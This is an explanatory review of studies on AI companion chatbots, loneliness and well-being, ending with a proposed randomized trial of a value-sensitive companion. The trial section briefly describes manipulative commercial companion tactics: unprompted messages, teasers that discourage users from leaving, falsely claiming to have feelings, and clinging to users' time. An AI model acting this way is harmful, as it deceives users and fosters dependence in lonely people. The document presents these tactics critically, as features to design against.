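An average effect near zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. In the earlier Character.AI survey, which gives the most detailed picture, intense use initially appeared to be associated with higher well-being, especially among people who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful, according to Stanford HAI. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower well-being, and this link was strongest for those who had come mainly for companionship.

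Zhang and colleagues found that people who disclosed more sensitive matters to their chatbots had lower well-being, the reverse of the usual pattern in human relationships. They surveyed people at a single point in time, so the result may arise because people with more troubles have more to disclose. The researchers suspect a vicious circle, in which isolation leads people to a companion and the companion leaves them less time for others. Folk and Dunn's results are consistent with this.

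*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites contrary evidence from a large survey of Japanese adults, in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. The two surveys may disagree because they covered different products and cultures, or because different kinds of lonely people start using companions in each country. Neither survey establishes how companions affect lonely people.

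Trials could show whether companions leave severely lonely people better off, but they have mostly recruited students or general samples of adults willing to take part in online research. Dunn calls the question urgent and unanswered. She advises treating companions as snacks: "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them".

Some people may also benefit from a chatbot that helps them with a human relationship. In an experiment that Dunn describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. This is better evidence than most for the idea that people can use companions to practice, though it concerns one conversation rather than a whole social life.

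### What the scales measure

Loneliness is the gap between the contact people have and the contact they want, so someone can be content alone or lonely in a marriage. Researchers often measure it with versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. De Freitas and colleagues used three items about the present moment, such as "I feel left out". Guingrich and Graziano used all 20 items, which include "I am no longer close to anyone". A pleasant chat can easily change someone's answer to the first statement but shouldn't change an honest answer to the second. The choice of items alone could explain part of the difference in results between the 15-minute experiments and the trial of Replika.

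Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more care, closeness and belonging in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. A company could therefore truthfully report that its users feel cared for even if their loneliness has barely changed.

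Flourishing is harder to measure because it covers more. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six items, on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They did not measure purpose or autonomy, which are also part of flourishing. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks after their experiment ended, people who had gone two weeks without AI scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both autonomy and feeling competent than people who had stopped for a day. Neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks without AI, so both need confirming.

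All of these studies collected data only from users, not from indirect stakeholders such as their friends and spouses. Zhang and colleagues note that when someone turns from friends to a companion, the friends lose company too. By every study's measures, a companion that left its user slightly happier and the user's husband much lonelier would count as a success.

### Why the findings seem to disagree

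Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are set beside what each compared.

| Study | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A chatbot for simple tasks | 15 minutes | Less lonely with a companion |
| Li | A journal, and a human peer | 2 weeks | Companion no better than the journal; the peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness |
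| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | 6 weeks | Slightly less lonely with the app |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Later access to the app | 6 months | Better mental health with the app |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | No separate group | 1 year | Heavier use came before greater isolation, on one of two measures |

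A conversation with a companion brings relief, but daily conversations over two or three weeks have not made people measurably less lonely than keeping a journal or doing a crossword. Over a year, heavier use is associated with slightly worse outcomes, for reasons that remain uncertain. These results are compatible because a habit can be pleasant each time without having any overall benefit, and can be mildly harmful if it replaces something better.

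The evidence can't yet show that apps designed for well-being work and ordinary companions do not. The control groups in the trials of Flourish and Mindsurf had nothing to do, whereas those in the trials by Li and by Guingrich and Graziano had a daily activity. Purpose-built apps may have done better because of their design, or because a waiting list is easier to outperform than a word game. Both explanations could be partly right, and Mindsurf's effect is large and lasting enough that expectation alone seems unlikely to explain all of it.

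The alternative to a companion also varies from person to person. A student surrounded by other students could realistically talk to a peer instead, and a companion compares badly with that. Someone housebound may otherwise be alone, and doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier. A single verdict on companions would therefore be wrong for many people.

### A trial of a value-sensitive companion

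No published study seems to have compared a companion built by value-sensitive design with an ordinary one. The experiments on warmth and agreement vary one trait of a chatbot, and the trials of Flourish and Mindsurf compare a whole product with no product. A direct comparison would need two companions that differ only in their design.

Researchers could recruit adults who already want a companion and randomly assign them to four groups. One would get a companion with common commercial features, such as unprompted messages and teasers that arouse curiosity when users say goodbye. Another would get a value-sensitive version with the same underlying model, persona, voice and memory. It would let people leave freely, never falsely claim to have feelings, and help them contact other people. A third group would text a human partner, and the fourth would play word games. Both companions would need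 the same crisis safeguards, and the researchers would have to leave out tactics already known to be dangerous, even though this would make the two companions less different.

Participants should use the companions as much or as little as they like. De Freitas, Guingrich and Kirk's teams all set a daily amount of use, which makes groups easy to compare but prevents a clinging companion from taking up more of someone's time. Participants would know they had a companion but not which version, so expectations should affect both groups about equally.

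The main outcomes could be loneliness, measured on a multi-item scale, and hours spent with other people. The researchers should also measure purpose and autonomy and, with both people's consent, ask a participant's friend or partner how the relationship has been. They would survey everyone, including people who had quit, after six months and again three months after access ended. They would also ask about other apps, since someone given the calmer companion might go back to a clingier one.

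Such a trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 1,600 people at the end to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the deactivation experiment. That makes 6,400 people across the four groups, so the trial would have to enroll roughly 9,100 if 30% drop out. If a quarter of participants were socially isolated, each group would have about 400 of them at the end, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations among these people, about whom least is known.

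The researchers should define success in advance. The value-sensitive companion would count as better if its users were less lonely or saw other people more, and did no worse on the other measure, even if they opened the app half as often. An independent team should hold the data, because a company that saw retention fall by half would have a strong reason to change the definition of success.

Even a clear result for one companion would not show whether value-sensitive design works, since a talented team might have built a good companion without it. To test the method itself, researchers would need several teams to build companions with it and several to build them without it, all with the same brief and budget. That would be expensive, but researchers could start with prototypes and a few hundred users for each, to find out whether the method at least produces companions that behave differently.
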